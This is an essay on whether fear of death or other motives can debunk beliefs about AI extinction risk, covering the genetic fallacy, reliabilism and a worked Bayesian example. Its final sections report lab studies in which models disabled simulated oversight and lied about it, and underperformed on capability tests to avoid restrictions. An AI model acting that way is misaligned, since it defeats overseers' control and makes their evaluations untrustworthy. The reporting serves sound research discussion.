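If successionism turned out to be motivated by fear of death, its opponents might think they could ignore the arguments for it. They might respond the same way to Kulveit's account, in which the view spreads because it relieves distress about AI. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it uses the cause of a belief to show that the belief is unjustified. Anyone can make such an argument against any view of AI. Against a woman who thinks the risk of extinction from AI is low, it has three steps.

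1. She believes this because the belief protects her from the fear of death.
2. The fear would have led her to the same belief even if the risk were high.
3. Her belief is therefore unjustified.

The evidence for the claim about her motive is poor. Reminders of death have only small effects in the larger studies, and even a real effect on the average person would not show that fear had influenced her. Most beliefs also have several causes, and she may have been reassured by reading about how companies test their AI systems. If she would have reached the same view without fearing death, her belief doesn't depend on that fear.

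The claim that her motive is unrelated to whether the belief is true is more plausible, since a reassuring belief is just as comforting when it is wrong. But fear can also make people look harder at the evidence. A man who is afraid of flying may know more about plane crashes than any of his friends, and what he knows is no less accurate because fear made him look it up. Fear does damage when it determines what he concludes or which evidence he is willing to read, but it may even help if it only makes him take up the question.

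### Why a bad origin does not make a belief false

People commit the genetic fallacy when they conclude that a belief is false because of where it came from. "Genetic" here refers to the belief's origin. The Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021) discusses an attempt to discredit smoking bans by pointing out that Nazi Germany had one. The attempt fails because there is overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful, and people would have discovered this harm even if the Nazi party had never existed.

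Psychological causes can be just as irrelevant. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* mentions speculation that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if this were true, it would cast no doubt on his claims. To reject them, a critic has to find a flaw in the reasons he gave.

In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan (2019) describes a case in which judging ideas by their origin was dangerous. The Nazis condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including those of Hans Reichenbach, who lost his post in Berlin in 1933. Writing in Istanbul in 1938, Reichenbach insisted that how someone arrived at a theory is a different question from whether it is justified. He seems to have drawn this distinction to answer the Nazis.

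A terrified person who says that AI won't cause extinction may still be right. But the debunking argument claims only that her belief is unjustified, and pointing out the genetic fallacy isn't enough to refute that claim.

### When the origin does matter

According to reliabilism, a theory in the philosophy of knowledge, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives no reason to think that a room is at 20 degrees, even when the room happens to be at that temperature. Srinivasan uses the term "alethic indifference" for the charge that a belief came from a process that we have no independent reason to expect will lead to the truth.

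She thinks the critic's best hope is to argue that such a process is unsafe, meaning that it could easily have led to a false belief. Her example is someone who believes, out of wishful thinking, that Donald Trump won't be re-elected. Trump did lose in 2020, a year after she gave the example, but anyone who had believed it only out of hope would have been right by luck. Someone who had studied swing-state polls might have had good grounds for the same belief.

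A belief's origin can also count in its favour. Klement, in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, describes arguments in which the best explanation for a belief is that it is true. If several strangers separately report a fire in the same street, there probably is one. Many AI researchers are worried about AI, and one explanation is that they have seen something worrying. If fear of death explained their worry equally well, their worry would be weaker evidence of danger, but any results they had published would be as strong as before.

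Srinivasan herself doubts that debunking arguments can show that a belief falls short of knowledge. One of her objections is that the critic has to decide which process produced the belief, and can't do so without taking sides. She imagines a critic who calls her feminism a product of left-wing indoctrination. She would answer that it comes from reflecting on women's experiences, including her own. Choosing between these descriptions requires first judging whether her reasons are good. Similarly, a critic may say that an engineer believes AI is dangerous because he is afraid, while the engineer says he believes it because of laboratory results. Nobody can tell which description is better without looking at the results.

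Her other objection is that the argument defeats itself. Philosophers who trained at Oxford in recent years are much more likely than others to accept the principle that knowledge must be safe. If a belief that depends on accidents like where someone trained is unjustified, so is the critic's belief in the principle. A psychologist who attributed every opinion about AI to the fear of death would have a similar problem, because the explanation would apply to his own opinions about AI.

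These objections are strongest against arguments about whole areas of belief. A narrower argument can still hold. If experiments showed that frightened people misjudge a certain kind of risk, and one man was frightened and had no other grounds for his view, he would have good reason to doubt it. But that reason would come mostly from the experiments, and nobody has yet run them for AI.

### The charge against every side

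Critics accuse people who fear AI of acting out a religious apocalypse. In *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, retells a story from the online forum LessWrong about a future AI that tortures for ever anyone who heard about it and didn't help to create it. He calls this "AI hell". He thinks the technology world keeps repeating religious patterns because people evolved them to deal with anxieties about life, death and the future.

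The story is an easy target, because hardly any argument about AI risk depends on it, and the forum's founder banned discussion of it. Alex Sarkissian, a Buddhist chaplain, gives a more general reply in *What AI Has To Do With Death*. He finds the avoidance of death almost everywhere in the debate about AI, but he doesn't believe that worry about extinction is just unconscious death anxiety. Although he warns that alarm can turn into panic, he thinks people have looked at the state of the world and responded sanely. In support, he mentions that serious people believe in the risk and that 77 per cent of Americans are concerned about it. Those facts make the worry respectable, but they don't show how large the risk is.

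People who dismiss the danger of AI are told they are in denial. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, distinguish "denialists", who reject the idea of danger, from sceptics, who accept some risk but doubt its extent. They say at the start that they will implicitly reveal the critics' motivations. Later they concede that they "cannot in good faith comment" on whether any sceptic has a hidden motive, and suggest that readers consider the question for both sides. The concession is fair, but it leaves little support for using "denialist" to describe anyone's psychology.

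People who dismiss the danger from AI can reply by giving their reasons. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including Roman Yampolskiy and the computer scientist Yann LeCun. LeCun argued that superintelligence will emerge gradually and that countermeasures will keep pace with it. For example, if an AI tries to manipulate someone, that person's own AI assistant will block it like a spam filter. Yampolskiy argued that permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to have no faults for a century or more, and that extinction allows no second chance. Both men regarded extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. Learning that either man feared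 death would not settle those questions.

Critics accuse enthusiasts of wanting to live for ever. Sarkissian believes that the AI and longevity movements both see death as a problem for technology to solve. He points out that Sam Altman has invested hundreds of millions of dollars in anti-ageing companies and that Peter Thiel wants to be frozen and revived. Epstein describes the technology world as obsessed with immortality and quotes Becker's phrase "the denial of death".

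An enthusiast could answer that this motive isn't hidden, since someone who spends a fortune trying not to die clearly knows that he will. Sarkissian accepts that wanting a long and healthy life isn't wrong. He also reports the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that slowing AI down amounts to murder, because advanced AI could prevent deaths from car crashes and pandemics. Someone with no interest in living longer could also ask whether AI would save those lives and how many others it might endanger. The charge does have some force against the enthusiasts' forecasts, because someone who badly wants a cure for ageing may overestimate how soon AI will find one.

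If nearly everyone fears death, as terror management theory holds, that fear alone can't explain why LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree. A critic who uses it against only one of them needs evidence that it has affected him more than the other.

### An invented example of motivated advice

An adviser's motives matter more when the listener can't check what he says. In an example with invented figures, a minister who knows nothing about AI asks an adviser whether the risk is low or high. If the risk is low, he says so with probability 0.8. If it is high, he wrongly says that it is low with probability 0.3. The answer "low" is then about 2.7 times as likely when the risk is low as when it is high, a number called the likelihood ratio (0.8 / 0.3). If the minister began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely, hearing "low" should make her 73 per cent confident that the risk is low (0.8 /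 (0.8 + 0.3)).

Now suppose that a motive makes 20 per cent of advisers say "low" whatever the truth, while the rest answer as before. The probability of hearing "low" becomes

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84 if the risk is low

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44 if the risk is high

The ratio falls to 1.9, and the minister should be only 66 per cent confident.

| Share of advisers who say "low" whatever the truth | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that the risk is low |
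|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 73% |
| 20% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 58% |
| All | 1.0 | 50% |

The motive weakens the advice without reversing it. Even if every adviser had the motive, the minister's estimate of the risk would only return to what it was before she heard the advice, and she would have no reason to conclude that the risk is high. Nobody knows what share of advisers have such a motive. Given the small effects of death reminders, 20 per cent may be too high for the fear of death, and a salary or a political loyalty might easily have a larger effect.

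The opposite answer, "high", is as strong as evidence as it would be if nobody had the motive, because it can't come from an adviser who always says "low". The probability of hearing "high" is 0.56 if the risk is high and 0.16 if it is low, a ratio of 3.5, the same as without the motive. The minister should then be 78 per cent confident that the risk is high.

Agreement among advisers can mislead the minister if they share a motive. Suppose ten advisers work in one office, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the motive governs all of them and an 80 per cent chance that it governs none. If all ten say "low", the minister should be only 59 per cent confident that they are right, which is less than if she had heard it from just one of them. Their complete agreement makes it more likely that the motive governs them, because honest advisers make mistakes, and ten of them judging separately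 would all say "low" only about 11 per cent of the time even if that were the right answer.

Advice would be evidence against its own conclusion only if the motive were much stronger when the danger was real. Denial might work like that, because frightening evidence gives people more to deny. But with these figures, the motive would have to govern more than 71 per cent of advisers when the risk was high and none when it was low. The experiments on death reminders don't suggest an effect nearly that large.

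### Checks on one's own view

It is more useful for people to look for signs of such a motive in their judgements than to ask themselves whether they are afraid, because a defence that works would leave them calm. Someone with a firm view of AI risk, in either direction, could try the following.

- Write the argument out in full, including the parts that seem too obvious to mention. In the podcast interviews, Koçak and colleagues found that the case for about three-quarters of the conclusions left out at least one premise. Speakers left nearly a third of their claims about causes unstated. A wish can easily survive in a premise that nobody has looked at.
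- Imagine that a study you have just accepted had reached the opposite conclusion by the same methods, and ask whether you would have looked for faults in it.
- Imagine learning that you will die next year whatever happens with AI. This might reasonably change how fast you want AI to develop, but it gives you no new information about whether AI will cause extinction. If your estimate moves, something other than evidence is affecting it.
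- Make predictions with dates, such as what AI systems will be able to do in twelve months, and keep a record. If you are usually wrong in the direction you hoped for, a motive is one possible cause.
- Look for people whose conclusions disappoint them, such as an investor in AI who has come to think it dangerous, or a campaigner against AI who has come to think it safe. The minister's example shows why their opinions deserve extra weight.

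Nobody appears to have tested whether these checks improve people's judgements about AI risk. The closest evidence comes from research on people who rely too much on automated advice. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite findings that slow, deliberate thinking can counteract common mental shortcuts, such as settling on the first suggestion or favouring information that fits what one already believes. The same might hold for opinions about AI risk, but someone frightened by the subject could also use the extra time to find better excuses for his opinion.

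Discussion with opponents has a less encouraging record. Koçak and colleagues describe a project in which small groups of experts with opposing views on AI risk worked together for months and still converged very little. The experts may have had different theories of how AI will develop, which honesty about motives would not have reconciled, so the result doesn't show that hidden motives kept them apart.

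### What would settle the disagreement

When Koçak and colleagues compared the optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk across the whole podcast, they looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. About 40 per cent of these concerned causes, 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent current facts and only 11 per cent values. The guests of one podcast may not be typical, and the study did not try to explain why they said what they did. A motive could still have influenced their arguments, most easily their forecasts, which nobody can check yet. But evidence about how AI systems behave can correct a forecast whether it came from fear or careful study.

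Bengio and colleagues describe how experts differ on "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Some experts consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others consider them implausible, either because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Researchers can investigate each of the three conditions the worst outcomes would require: an AI system's ability to escape control, its tendency to use that ability and an environment that gave it the chance.

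Researchers have already found evidence that both sides can use. In one laboratory study, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when told that a high score would restrict their use. But models also tended to fail on long tasks and couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers for copies of themselves. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, but that those abilities were improving.

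Their evidence dates from before December 2025, and AI has advanced quickly since then, so anyone using their conclusions now should look for newer tests. They also found too little evidence to say whether the behaviour seen in laboratories would grow into a real loss of control as systems improve. The case that the risk is low will be stronger if monitoring keeps catching deception in more capable models, and weaker if those models learn to deceive without being caught. To judge the size of the risk, people have to study what AI systems can do, what they tend to do and how well anyone can stop them, and knowing who is afraid of death can't replace that work.
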